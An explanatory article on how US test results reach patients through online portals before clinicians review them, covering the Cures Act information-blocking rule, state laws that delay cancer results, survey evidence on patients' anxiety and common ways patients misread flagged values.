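# AI Interpreters Between Patients and Their Test Results

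## How results came to reach patients before their doctors

In the United States, most medical test results appear on the patient portal, the secure website or app where patients read their records and message their care team, as soon as the laboratory or radiologist finalizes them. The ordering clinician, the doctor or other professional who requested the test and has to act on it, often has not looked yet. Many patients now ask an AI interpreter about their results. An AI interpreter is any AI system that explains a patient's own test result to that patient, directly or through a clinician. Posting a result without waiting for a clinician to review it is called immediate release. It became the norm after a federal rule on access to health records took effect in April 2021, although most hospitals now go further than the rule requires.

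### What a test result contains

For example, a woman's doctor orders a routine metabolic panel, a set of 14 blood measurements, on a Friday morning. At seven that evening, she gets a notification on her phone and opens the portal. Thirteen results look unremarkable, but her potassium is listed as 5.3 mmol/L with an H beside it, and the clinic is closed until Monday.

The H is a flag, the mark a portal puts on a value outside the reference range, here 3.5 to 5.1. Laboratories usually set a reference range to include 95% of healthy people, so about one healthy person in 20 gets a flag on any one test. If the measurements on a panel of 14 varied independently, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%. They aren't fully independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but healthy people still commonly get a flag somewhere on a long panel.

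A flag also says little about how urgent a result is. A potassium of 5.3 can reflect kidney disease, a common blood-pressure drug, or just red cells that burst in the tube before analysis. A potassium well above 6 can mean a dangerous heart rhythm. Laboratories treat a result that extreme as a critical value, meaning that it may signal immediate danger, and federal rules require them to immediately alert whoever ordered the test. The woman's 5.3 doesn't require an alert, so it waits in her doctor's inbox with the rest of Friday's results.

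Other results have no numbers to flag. Radiologists and pathologists describe scans and tissue samples in prose meant for other clinicians. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) reproduces a brain-scan report from a patient with a slow-growing tumor. The report describes a "new enhancing nodular FLAIR hyperintensity" beside the cavity left by surgery, "suspicious for tumor progression". FLAIR is a type of MRI image, a hyperintensity is a bright area on it, and "enhancing" means that the area took up contrast dye. A neurologist can read this at a glance, but most patients will understand only the last four words quoted, which express a suspicion that the radiologist has not confirmed.

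Most of the results that health systems and laws treat as sensitive, meaning likely to distress or expose the patient, are reports of this kind. Cancer and genetic findings are the usual examples. There is no agreed list of sensitive results, and none of the state lists described below includes a metabolic panel.

### Release before 2021

Until 2021 each health care organization decided for itself what to show patients online and when. Researchers who surveyed patients about the change wrote in The Conversation that many organizations already shared the results of common tests, but that health systems often delayed a new cancer diagnosis or an HIV result so that a clinician could talk to the patient first, and some kept such results off the portal. *Real-Time Access to Electronic Health Record via a Patient Portal* (van Kuppenveld, van Os-Medendorp and colleagues, 2020) lists portals on which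 staff released each result by hand, portals with a built-in delay of 48 hours, portals that timed release by type of result, and portals that showed everything in real time.

An embargo of a day or two gave the clinician time to call the patient. Manual release had a more obvious weakness, because patients could not see a result that their clinician had overlooked.

### What the information-blocking rule forbids

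Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016. Its provisions on health records responded largely to complaints that software vendors and hospitals were withholding data for commercial reasons, rather than to concerns about the timing of bad news. The Act bans information blocking, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency for health records technology, wrote the detailed rule, which has applied since 5 April 2021. Information blocking means anything an organization does that will probably hinder people from seeing, sharing or using electronic health records, unless another law requires it or one of the rule's exceptions covers it. For the first eighteen months the rule covered only a core set of data, but that set included laboratory values and the text of radiology and pathology reports.

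The rule applies to health care providers (including laboratories), developers of certified health records software, and the networks that exchange records. It does not cover insurers or makers of consumer apps unless they also fit one of those categories. A provider breaks the rule only if it knows that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with access, whereas a developer or network can break it if it should have known that the practice was likely to interfere. Developers and networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while providers risk reduced payments under certain Medicare programs.

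*Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists six exceptions that let an organization turn down a request for information altogether: preventing harm, privacy, security, infeasibility, software maintenance and legal risk around reproductive care. The exception for preventing harm matters most for test results, and its conditions are narrow.

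An organization may withhold a result to prevent harm only if it reasonably believes that doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm, and it may withhold no more than necessary. Either a licensed professional who has treated the patient must have judged the risk in that patient's case, or the data must be suspect, for instance because the laboratory may have mixed up two samples. The organization must act under a written policy or on a determination specific to the facts. If the decision rests on a professional's judgment, the organization must respect any right the patient has to a review.

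When patients seek their own information, the Preventing Harm Exception allows a doctor to withhold it only to prevent danger to the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else, as ONC's *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize "substantial harm"* confirms. This standard comes from the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Distress does not qualify, so a doctor cannot hold back a biopsy report over the weekend because it might terrify the patient. The doctor probably can hold it back if the patient recently attempted suicide and the doctor judges that reading the report alone would endanger her life. A hospital cannot replace this individual judgment with a general policy. The American College of Physicians' *Exceptions to the Information-Blocking Rule* advises members that "blanket" delays of routine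 tests for the physician's review are not acceptable under this exception.

Patients have more freedom than hospitals to delay the release of results. Under the privacy exception, an organization may withhold information at a patient's request if it documents the request and did not improperly encourage it. Someone who would rather hear biopsy results from a doctor can therefore ask for them to be held.

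### From a ban on interference to immediate release

The rule sets no deadline for posting a result to a portal and does not require sending results to patients who have not asked for them. According to an article in The Conversation, the Cures Act also does not specify how information should reach the patient; organizations widely chose to comply by releasing everything through portals.

One reason for immediate release is that a patient who logs in to look for a result is, on any cautious reading of the rules, asking for it. A standing delay would then need an exception, and the harm exception does not cover one. Judging results patient by patient also takes clinicians' time, whereas records software can be set to release every result as soon as it is final. A large majority of patients also say they prefer immediate release.

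Descriptions of the law often skip this step. Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, write that the provisions "mandate" immediate release by all health care organizations. That is close to what a hospital's lawyers will advise, but it overstates the text of the law, which leaves hospitals some options. A hospital can telephone patients before finalizing their next appointment and let them silence notifications. Its clinicians can also explain when ordering a test that the result may reach the patient first, as Ross and colleagues recommend.

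Pollock and colleagues studied the change at Mayo Clinic, which kept a 36-hour embargo on radiology reports for nine months after the rule took effect and dropped it on 15 January 2022. Among outpatients who opened a report within a day of its release, the median time to open it under the embargo was 4.9 hours after release, or about 41 hours after the radiologist finalized it. Without the embargo, the median fell to 1.1 hours, and to 0.4 hours (24 minutes) among patients under 30. These medians don't represent patients in general, because they exclude anyone who took longer than a day. But a doctor who wants to speak to the patients who read promptly before they see their reports typically has about an hour.

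### State laws that delay sensitive results

State legislatures have reopened part of that gap, often after hearing from people who had read terrible news alone. Amanda Whatley told Virginia lawmakers that she learned through an app that her daughter was dying of leukemia, as Woods reported for the *Virginia Mercury*. In Colorado, state senator Lisa Frizell described opening her portal at night and finding the word "metastasis", according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmaker says some news should come from a doctor*. Medical societies have also pressed for the laws, and the American Medical Association has drafted a model bill, according to its *States move to give patients more control over test results*.

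The table uses four states' laws to show the range. Its sources are FindLaw's copy of California's statute (current to January 2026), the Kentucky Legislature's *Laboratory tests* (2022), the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 922* and the Code of Virginia's *Disclosure of laboratory test results* (2026).

| State | Results covered | Hold on electronic release | Earlier electronic release |
|---|---|---|---|
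| California | Positive HIV tests, hepatitis antigens, drug abuse, new or recurrent cancer in tissue or on a scan | Until a professional has discussed the result with the patient aloud; no fixed period | None before that conversation |
| Kentucky, from April 2022 | Pathology or radiology reports reasonably likely to show cancer; tests that could reveal genetic markers | 72 hours after finalization | If the provider directs it |
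| Texas, from September 2025 | Pathology or radiology reports reasonably likely to show cancer; tests that may reveal a genetic marker | Until the third day after the date of finalization | No provision |
| Virginia, signed April 2026 | Pathology or radiology reports reasonably likely to show cancer; tests that could reveal genetic markers | 72 hours after finalization | At the patient's request, in the patient's best interest, or where the software cannot hold back one result alone |

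Small differences in wording matter over a weekend. If a pathologist finalizes a worrying biopsy report at six on a Friday evening, the hold in Kentucky and Virginia runs until six on Monday evening, which leaves the clinician one working day to call. Texas counts calendar days instead of hours, and the third day after a Friday is Monday, so on a literal reading the report may appear just after midnight on Monday, before clinics open. California sets no time limit on the hold. If nobody reaches the patient, the report stays off the portal, although the clinician still has a separate duty to report results within a reasonable time.

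None of these laws stops a doctor from giving the news sooner in person or by phone, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* states this explicitly for the Texas law. The laws also don't cover the woman's Friday metabolic panel, so the results would reach her phone as fast in Austin as anywhere else.

These state laws are compatible with the federal rule because its definition of information blocking excludes practices that another law requires. A hospital that withholds a cancer report for 72 hours because Kentucky law requires it is therefore not blocking information. California requires a conversation before the result is released, which looks more like a legal precondition. The privacy exception allows an organization to withhold information until a precondition is met, provided it applies the precondition consistently and documents what it does. The protection ends when the state's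 waiting period does. The Texas Medical Association (TMA, 2025) tells its members that delaying a result beyond the state's three days counts as information blocking, even if the doctor wants more time to review it with the patient.

Texas and Virginia require the holds, but both statutes rule out any civil, criminal or administrative liability for ignoring them, so a hospital that keeps releasing all results immediately faces little risk of a penalty from either state. The College of American Pathologists' summary, *Virginia's EHR law*, describes the Virginia clause as protecting those who comply, but the enacted text protects those who don't.

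Colorado may go further. From July 2027, Frizell's bill would hold cancer-related results for three business days unless the patient or provider chose otherwise. It passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 5 on 29 April 2026. The last action listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026) is a House committee hearing on 5 May.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

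The federal government has meanwhile moved toward faster access. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a crackdown on information blocking in September 2025. By early 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the HHS inspector general were taking part in the effort, according to the law firm newsletter McDermott's *Information Blocking Archives*. In October 2026, Reynolds (2026), in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*, reported thousands of claims before federal regulators. These claims are allegations and cover every kind of interference with records, so the total doesn't measure how often hospitals withhold test results.

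In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would have changed the information-blocking exceptions. According to the law firm McDermott, it would have reduced the circumstances in which an organization may deny a request, mainly by tightening the exceptions for infeasibility and for the manner of sharing. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* on 26 October 2026 that the final version eased certification requirements for software developers and postponed the information-blocking proposals. The harm exception therefore stands as described above.

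A separate HIPAA rule, due for publication on 19 November 2026, cuts the time an organization has to answer a patient's formal request for records from 30 days to 15, with one extension of up to 30 days. Organizations must comply 240 days after publication, in July 2027, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The deadline changes little for results that already reach a portal within minutes. The rule also provides for free transfers of electronic records to health apps that patients choose, which could make it easier to move a whole record, rather than one pasted result, into an outside tool.

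### The Netherlands, England and the European Union

Immediate release is older than the American rule. In February 2015, University Medical Center Utrecht opened a portal that showed adult patients their laboratory, radiology and pathology results in real time, after a pop-up warning that a clinician might not have seen them. Staff could close the portal for an individual patient if they gave a reason, and the intensive care unit did so routinely. Over two years, with 190,000 patients entitled to use the portal, van Kuppenveld and colleagues found two incident reports, one formal complaint and three helpdesk queries about real-time disclosure. Those counts leave out patients who were upset but did not report it. When the hospital surveyed its staff, 32 of 216 respondents knew of patients who had had a bad experience with real-time disclosure, so such experiences were more common than the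 recorded complaints suggest, though the survey does not show how common.

In England, the NHS App generally shows patients the results of tests ordered by a general practitioner only after the practice has reviewed and filed them. Access to hospital results depends on the hospital.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, is closer to the American position. It gives patients a right to see their electronic health data immediately after a provider registers it, and for laboratory results and imaging reports that right applies from March 2031. But it explicitly lets member states delay access for a limited time, on grounds of patient safety and ethics, until a health professional can properly explain information that could significantly affect the patient's health.

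## Worry while waiting and after reading

Some patients are worse off for reading distressing results before a clinician explains them. State laws that hold back cancer reports, and the EU's permission to delay distressing results, are based on this risk. But in large surveys since 2021, nearly all portal users have wanted immediate release to continue. More than a quarter worry while they wait for a result, and roughly 5 to 8% feel more worried after reading one, with a higher share after tests that might reveal cancer.

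### What patients say they prefer

*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2022 survey of patients and caregivers who had opened results on the portals of four academic medical centers, in California, Colorado, Texas and Tennessee. Of the 43,380 people sent the survey, 8,139 responded. Among those who answered the question about timing, 95.7% wanted to keep receiving results as soon as they were available, even if their clinician had not reviewed them. Among people whose own result had not been normal, the figure was 95.3%.

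These respondents were not representative of patients in general. Their median age was 64, 85% were white, and about a third had a master's degree or doctorate. All of them already used a portal, so the survey missed any objections from people who avoid portals. However, interviews with poorer patients had similar results. In *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, many participants from a low-income community found waiting to hear from the clinician more stressful than receiving the result.

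Patients' answers change more when they are asked a different question. The American Medical Association's *Preventing patient harm* describes a survey of 1,000 patients in early 2022, when the association was campaigning for doctors to have more power to delay results. Asked whether they would like their clinician to contact them before a result appeared on the portal, 42.4% said yes, 42.6% said no and the rest were unsure. More than half of those who said no added that a debilitating, life-limiting or terminal illness would make a difference. The association appears to have added these people to the 42.4% to get its headline figure, that 65% want to speak to a physician before getting life-changing results.

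Cancer patients have a stronger preference for hearing from a doctor. UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026) reports that 75% of the more than 2,400 people with cancer surveyed would prefer to learn of a cancer diagnosis directly from their physician. The oncologist Sheena Bhalla led the survey.

In a study published in 2019, the radiologist Matthew Davenport and colleagues told patients how long they would have to wait for the doctor, which none of these questions did. They asked 418 outpatients who had just had a scan to choose between two scenarios in each of 12 pairs, such as an unreviewed report on the portal after three days or a conversation in the doctor's office after 14. Cancer Today reported that patients preferred the doctor if the wait was short, but switched to the portal once the delay exceeded six days for an office visit or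 11 days for a phone call. According to Radiology Business' *Patients want to learn imaging results as soon as possible*, the survey ended in February 2018, and patients who had used a portal before were less willing to wait. The thresholds are probably lower now that most patients are used to portals.

A patient can want both immediate access to results and a prompt call without contradiction. Liz Salmi, whose brain-scan report appeared in the previous section, writes in a paper she coauthored with Ross and colleagues that she would rather hear her results from her oncologist face to face, but would "absolutely not" wait 24 hours or longer for that.

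*Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* (Bell, Pipito and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 University of Pennsylvania patients whose genetic counselors had offered them either immediate release or a result that a professional would review first. Of these, 113 chose immediate release, but only 20 of those 113 would choose to see a future result with no professional review. For a future result, 44% of all respondents preferred a portal result with a message from the provider attached. This was the most popular option, though the counselors had not routinely offered it. Many of these patients evidently wanted an explanation to arrive with the result, which AI summaries are meant to provide.

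### Worry while waiting

For *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026) added questions to the questionnaire that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville sends patients after appointments. Between September and November 2025, 13,898 patients answered, and the researchers confirmed from records that each had opened a result in the previous 45 days. Of these patients, 28.0% said they had felt somewhat, very or extremely worried while waiting. They answered after seeing the result, so relief or bad news may have affected how they remembered the wait.

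Portal logs don't depend on memory, although they record behavior rather than feelings. In *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging*, Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2025) examined 968,774 results that 290,349 Vanderbilt patients read in 2022 and 2023, counting results that arrived within six hours of each other as one. For 25.9% of them, the patient "refreshed", meaning they opened the list of results after giving a sample and before the result was released, without opening any result.

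The researchers grouped tests by the hospital's release policy from before 2021. Patients refreshed for 39.3% of results that the hospital used to hold for 14 days, such as pathology and cytology reports, and for 24.9% of results that it had always released at once, such as metabolic panels. The comparison excluded radiology reports, which the hospital used to hold for three days. Women received 91% of the results once held for 14 days, and most of the recipients were under 50, so many of these tests may have been routine cervical screening rather than biopsies of suspected tumors.

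Patients also messaged their clinician within 24 hours of reading 21.1% of the results they had refreshed for, compared with 13.8% of the others. The probability of a message rose by about one percentage point with each extra refresh for routine results, and by 0.4 points for highly sensitive ones. Steitz and colleagues suggest that the patient's attitudes may matter more than the type of test. They also say that numbers on a routine panel may be harder to interpret, or that clinicians may prepare patients better for a biopsy. They treat refreshing as only a possible sign of worry, since some people who check repeatedly are simply organized or are waiting for several tests.

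It is less clear that waiting is worse than hearing bad news, though researchers in this field sometimes suggest it is. In *Is Waiting the Hardest Part?*, Sweeny and Falkenstein (2015) asked people to recall a wait that had ended badly, and also studied law graduates who were waiting for bar exam results and later learned they had failed. The first group was ambivalent about which was harder, and the emotion ratings in both studies were consistent with this.

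### Worry after reading

The 2022 survey at four centers is the usual source for how often reading a result makes people more worried. Its three main figures require some care to interpret.

| Group in the survey | More worried after reading | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who read a result before a clinician contacted them | 411 | 5,473 | 7.5% |
| Results that were not normal | 403 | 2,442 | 16.5% |
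| Normal results | 294 | 5,918 | 5.0% |

The second and third rows don't add up to the first. Together they come to 697 out of 8,360, but only 8,139 people took part. Steitz and colleagues don't explain this, but they let people tick every type of test they had received, so these two rows probably count tests, and someone with a blood test and a scan would appear twice. The proportions fit that reading. 6,276 people ticked 9,763 types of test between them, and 5,473 is 87% of those people, while 8,360 is 86% of those tests. If so, the 7.5% is a share of people, while the 16.5% and 5.0% are shares of reported tests.

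The "not normal" category also includes people who described their result as "other" or "unknown", who make up about a third of it. The difference in worry between normal and other results is still large, and it appeared at all four centers. The researchers placed each answer on a six-step scale from "never worried" to "much more worried" and adjusted for age, other illnesses, type of test and several other factors. The odds of a higher step were 2.71 times as great when the result was not normal (99% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.74). Of the people who looked at their results before a clinician contacted them, 45.9% felt less worried afterward.

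At Vanderbilt in 2025, Suresh and colleagues found that 4.6% of patients, or 629 people, felt more anxious after reading their results. This figure can't be subtracted from the 28.0% who worried while waiting, because the 28.0% measures a level of worry and the 4.6% measures a change. A patient who was extremely worried both before and after reading counts as unchanged.

In the Vanderbilt survey, an abnormal result did not clearly predict an increase in anxiety (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.43). Neither did having a test the hospital listed as sensitive, although 89.2% of patients had had at least one, leaving few for comparison. Tests that could diagnose cancer did predict an increase, with an odds ratio of 1.55 (1.13 to 2.10). From a baseline of 4.6%, that would mean an increase in anxiety for about 7 patients in 100. Higher anxiety beforehand was a stronger predictor,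 with an odds ratio of 2.02 compared with lower anxiety.

The two surveys have conflicting findings on abnormal results, probably because they determined abnormality differently. In 2022 patients judged for themselves whether a result was normal, and those frightened by a result may have been more likely to call it abnormal. In 2025 the researchers checked patients' records for any abnormal result in the previous 45 days. The typical patient had received six tests in that time, and 68% had at least one abnormal result. Many of these results may have been as minor as a potassium of 5.3, and probably not all of them caused alarm. The 2025 survey also didn't separate out patients who had read their results before hearing from a clinician, which may help explain its lower overall figure.

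### Comparing portals with other ways of hearing

All the patients in these three studies attended hospitals that released results immediately. An abnormal result can frighten people however they hear about it, and without a comparison group that had to wait for a clinician to call, the studies can't show how much of the worry came from immediate release.

The nearest thing to a large comparison is an older Canadian survey. *The Effects of Web-Based Patient Access to Laboratory Results in British Columbia* (Mák, Smith Fowler and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 2,047 users of an online results service and 1,245 people without online access. Within a few days, 84% of the online group had their results, compared with 38% of the others. Afterward, 13.8% of those who had first learned their result online rated their anxiety at 50 or more out of 100, compared with 14.9% of those who had learned it another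 way, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers weighted the groups for abnormal results but could not assign people to them at random. The survey also covered laboratory tests, which rarely bring the kind of news that a biopsy does.

The only comparison for more serious results is very small. Among the Pennsylvania patients with a positive genetic result, 6 of the 12 who saw it first on the portal reported a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with 3 of the 14 who heard from a professional. With so few patients, Bell and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance (p = 0.128), and the data are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

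### Learning of cancer alone

Most results aren't terrible news, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how people react when they open a report and find that they have cancer. Even the Vanderbilt figure for cancer-diagnostic tests includes patients whose tests found no cancer.

AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access* reports that 170 of the 2,412 respondents (7%) in Bhalla's survey first learned of their cancer through the portal, and 59% of those were alone at the time. Among people whose cancer had come back, 27% learned of the recurrence through the portal. The diagnoses dated from 2019 to 2023, some of them before the federal rule, so the share today is probably higher than 7%.

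In the portal group, only 14% of patients discussed the result with their clinical team within a day, 45% within three days and 78% within a week. A three-day hold like Kentucky's would therefore have ended before most of them had talked to their clinical team, unless the hold had prompted clinicians to call sooner.

One caregiver told the American Medical Association about a sister-in-law whose breast cancer pathology report appeared late on a Friday, after her surgeon's office had closed. The report showed cancer at the edge of the removed tissue and in three lymph nodes, and she could not reach anyone involved in her care over the weekend.

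Yet 54% of the people who had learned of their cancer from the portal would choose the portal again, while 42% would rather hear from a clinician. A woman with a rare blood cancer, interviewed for *Implications of Patient Portal Transparency in Oncology*, was glad to have learned of it alone, "in the privacy of my home where it's quiet". Six of the 13 oncologists in the same study described a patient who became anxious after wrongly believing that the cancer had returned. Among the patients whom the oncologists referred to the researchers because of such incidents, one reported no stress and another said her anxiety had risen "a little bit".

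Delaying every result looks hard to justify on this evidence. If the Vanderbilt percentages held for all 290,349 patients in the portal-log study, about 13,000 would have felt worse after reading, but about 81,000 would have worried while waiting, and a general delay would prolong that wait. It also wouldn't help people whose distress comes from the diagnosis itself. Rosenbloom, Steitz and DesRoches (2026), in *A new cancer diagnosis is never good*, add that delay can increase the risk of missed follow-up, and argue for letting patients control their notifications instead. A short hold on cancer reports alone is easier to defend, because the added worry is concentrated there and most patients would rather hear those results from a doctor. Still, many would choose the portal again and so have a reason to want an opt-out, which Virginia's law provides and the Texas law does not.

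### A conversation when the test is ordered

Ross and colleagues distinguish distress at bad news, which they consider unavoidable, from distress at not knowing what a phrase means or when someone will call. The woman with a potassium of 5.3 has only the second kind. Salmi's report, which included the phrase "suspicious for tumor progression", caused both.

The Canadian survey somewhat supports this distinction. Among people who first learned their results online, 20.0% of those who were unsure whether they needed to follow up with their doctor scored 50 or more for anxiety, compared with 11.9% of those who were sure. Anxious people may also find instructions less clear, so the confusion didn't necessarily cause the anxiety.

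Ross and colleagues propose that clinicians deal with the second kind of distress before it arises, in a five-step conversation when they order the test:

1. Tell the patient that the result may appear before the clinician can get in touch.
2. Explain that the patient can look immediately or wait to hear from the clinician.
3. Recommend a trusted source for patients who do look, such as MedlinePlus, the National Library of Medicine's website for the public.
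4. Describe the best and worst cases, and how the clinician would contact the patient in each.
5. Ask what questions the patient has.

A routine cholesterol test may need only a sentence about the portal, while genetic tests, pathology and complex scans warrant all five steps. The second step would be new to many patients. In a 2024 US survey, reported in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, only a third of respondents said they had been able to decide how to receive their results.

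In the 2022 survey, however, people who had received "precounseling" before a test were not clearly less worried afterward (pooled odds ratio 0.70, 99% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.59), although they were less worried at two of the four centers. Ross and colleagues reply that precounseling was an undefined yes-or-no item that could cover anything from a thorough conversation to a passing remark. The wording supports them, since the question asked whether a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for the test, and explaining the reason is not one of the five steps. Also, 92.3% of respondents said yes, which left few people for comparison, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or some harm.

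This reply removes an objection but doesn't show that the conversation works. The Pennsylvania patients all had genetic counseling before their tests, more preparation than most clinicians could offer, and some still panicked. One searched online despite being told not to, and mistook a harmless finding for a dangerous mutation. The patient would normally have turned to their father for reassurance, but he had died of pancreatic cancer. The counselor helped by calling within an hour of getting a message.

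Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their conversation still has to be measured, and suggest tracking patients' anxiety during the wait and how soon a clinician contacts them. Describing the worst case to someone who had not thought of it could make the wait harder. The fourth step also commits the clinician to contacting the patient in the way described, and a patient who is promised a call and doesn't get one may worry more than if nobody had mentioned a call.

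## How patients misread results

Most Americans who can see their test results online read them before hearing from a clinician, and two thirds of those who do say they understood them well or very well. But when researchers showed 1,817 adults a mock results page and asked which values were abnormal, only half identified the diabetes result.

### Who reads first, and how well they think they understand

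The national figures come from the 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey, which the National Cancer Institute ran on paper and online. Jemar Bather of New York University led one of the two analyses, whose findings appear in Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026). Chelsea Richwine of ONC led the other, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*. Together they give three figures for the share of people who viewed their results before hearing from a physician, because the teams calculated it for different groups of people.

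| Adults with a test in the past year | Respondents | Read a result before hearing from a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with complete answers (Richwine) | 6,045 | 57.6% |
| Those offered online access to their records (Bather) | 4,982 | 68.6% |
| Those who had used a portal in the past year (Richwine) | 4,485 | 76% |

The early readers, roughly 3,400 respondents, are probably much the same people in every row. The 57.6% figure is for patients in general, while the 76% figure is for people who already use a portal. Only 27% of the sampled households returned a complete questionnaire, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

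The survey also asked early readers how well they understood their results and what the results meant for their care. In Bather's analysis, 34.9% answered "very well", 31.7% "well", 26.8% "fairly well" and 6.6% "poorly". Bather's team classed only the last group as having poor comprehension. Richwine's team did not count "fairly well" as understanding, and so reported that 66% understood their results.

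Richwine and colleagues contrast that 66% with the 89% of portal users who found information in their portal easy to understand. Part of the gap exists because they counted "somewhat easy" as a success but "fairly well" as a failure. Counting "fairly well" as a success would have raised the figure for test results to about 93%.

These ratings differed most clearly by digital literacy. Among early readers with the lowest digital literacy scores, 53% said they understood their results well or very well, compared with 77% of those with the highest. Bather's team found that poor comprehension was 69% more common among people who had experienced discrimination in medical care, and half as common with each extra point on a score for how well clinicians communicate. Poor comprehension was also more than three times as common in the Midwest as in the Northeast. But only about 200 respondents can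 have answered "poorly", and Medical Economics notes that the regional estimates are imprecise and some associations may be due to chance.

### Why self-ratings can hide mistakes

A patient may see an H (for "high") beside her potassium result and feel sure, mistakenly, that it proves she has kidney disease. She will say on the survey that she understood her result very well, which is the same answer that someone who read it correctly would give.

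Comparing the survey with the mock results page suggests that this happens. Among early readers, self-rated understanding barely varied with education. But in the experiment reported in *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman (2014) estimated that 77% of people with diabetes who had high numeracy and health literacy would spot the abnormal value, compared with 38% of those who scored low on both. Education isn't the same as numeracy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

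About nine in ten of the Pennsylvania genetics patients reported their own result correctly. But Bell and colleagues found that seven of the 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance described their result as negative. Such a variant is a genetic change that the laboratory can't yet classify as harmful or harmless. Mistaking it for a negative result is less dangerous than mistaking it for a harmful mutation, since doctors don't usually change treatment because of an uncertain variant. However, laboratories sometimes reclassify these variants, and a patient who remembers a negative result has no reason to ask about it later.

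People can also underrate their understanding of test results. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies, including a survey of 276 adults with chronic conditions. Most of those adults scored well on questions about hypothetical results but rated their understanding as low.

### A flag taken for disease

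One woman in the review saw an abnormal result on a weekend and thought she had cancer until she reached her doctor on the next business day. Many people seem to treat the edge of the reference range as the line between health and illness. *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants saw a mildly raised value for ALT, a liver enzyme, on a plain number line. The clinicians advising the researchers did not consider this value urgent, but 56% of participants said they would contact their doctor urgently or go to a hospital.

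Laboratories set reference ranges in a way that flags some healthy people's results as abnormal. On a panel of 14 independent tests, a healthy person has a 36% chance of exactly one flag and a 15% chance of two or more, for a 51% chance of at least one. With 28 tests, the chance of at least one flag rises to 76%.

Many tests respond to the same things, so their results are not independent. On a metabolic panel, urea nitrogen and creatinine both rise when the kidneys filter less blood, and total protein includes albumin, which the panel also lists separately. In 2014, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues made up results for some of their mock pages to match a passing viral infection, which put nine values out of range. A patient could easily mistake these for nine separate problems.

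Because of this clustering, more of the flags fall on the same people, so fewer people get any. The average stays at 14 × 0.05, or 0.7 flags per healthy person. If all 14 results always rose and fell together, only 5% of healthy people would have a flag. The true figure for a metabolic panel is between 5% and 51%, probably toward the upper end, because most pairs of its tests are only loosely related.

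### An in-range value taken for health

Patients also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an unflagged result means they're healthy. Thirteen of the results on the woman's Friday panel looked normal, but a metabolic panel doesn't count blood cells or look for tumors, so it can't rule out anemia or most cancers.

A value inside the standard range can be a warning. Hemoglobin A1c measures average blood sugar over about three months, and a common standard range is 4.5 to 5.7%. *Improving the Understanding of Test Results by Substituting (Not Adding) Goal Ranges* (Scherer, Witteman and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that older people with type 2 diabetes died more often when their doctors aimed for an A1c below 6.0% than when the target was 7.0 to 7.9%. For some patients on glucose-lowering drugs, an A1c in the standard range may therefore mean too much medication.

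People also rely on flags to find abnormal values. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022), Monkman, MacDonald and colleagues gave a mock laboratory report to 25 people without medical training. Six people missed each flagged value, while 20 missed an abnormal value that had no flag. Removing flags to spare patients unnecessary alarm would therefore make abnormal values easier to miss. The page that half of the 1,817 adults misread had no flags either, because the researchers had copied a medical center's portal that showed flags only to clinicians.

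### Words that mislead

In medicine, a positive result means the laboratory found what it was testing for, which is often bad news. One patient interviewed for a study in Lustria and colleagues' review was unsure whether "positive" meant good news. It isn't clear how common this confusion is. According to *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a 2025 review, members of the public seemed to understand medical phrases well when surveyed, but patients discussing their own results said such phrases made the results harder to understand.

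The word "high" can mislead in the same way. Many participants in design workshops assumed that a higher HDL cholesterol level was bad, although higher HDL usually goes with a lower risk of heart disease.

Radiology reports are even harder to understand because much of their meaning depends on how the radiologist hedges. "Cannot exclude", which some radiologists use almost routinely, may express much less concern than the "suspicious for" in Salmi's report. A patient who doesn't know these conventions could read "suspicious for" as a confirmed recurrence and "cannot exclude" as a suspicion the radiologist didn't have.

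The available measurements cover whole reports rather than particular phrases. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, a 2026 study, participants answered 69% of comprehension questions correctly after reading original CT reports, 54% after reading MRI reports, and 51% after reading pathology reports.

### One value without its history

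A potassium result of 5.3 means something different for a patient whose last five results were 5.2 or 5.3 than for one whose result last month was 4.1. Both results get the same H flag, for "high". An AI interpreter can't tell the two cases apart either if the patient pastes in only the latest result.

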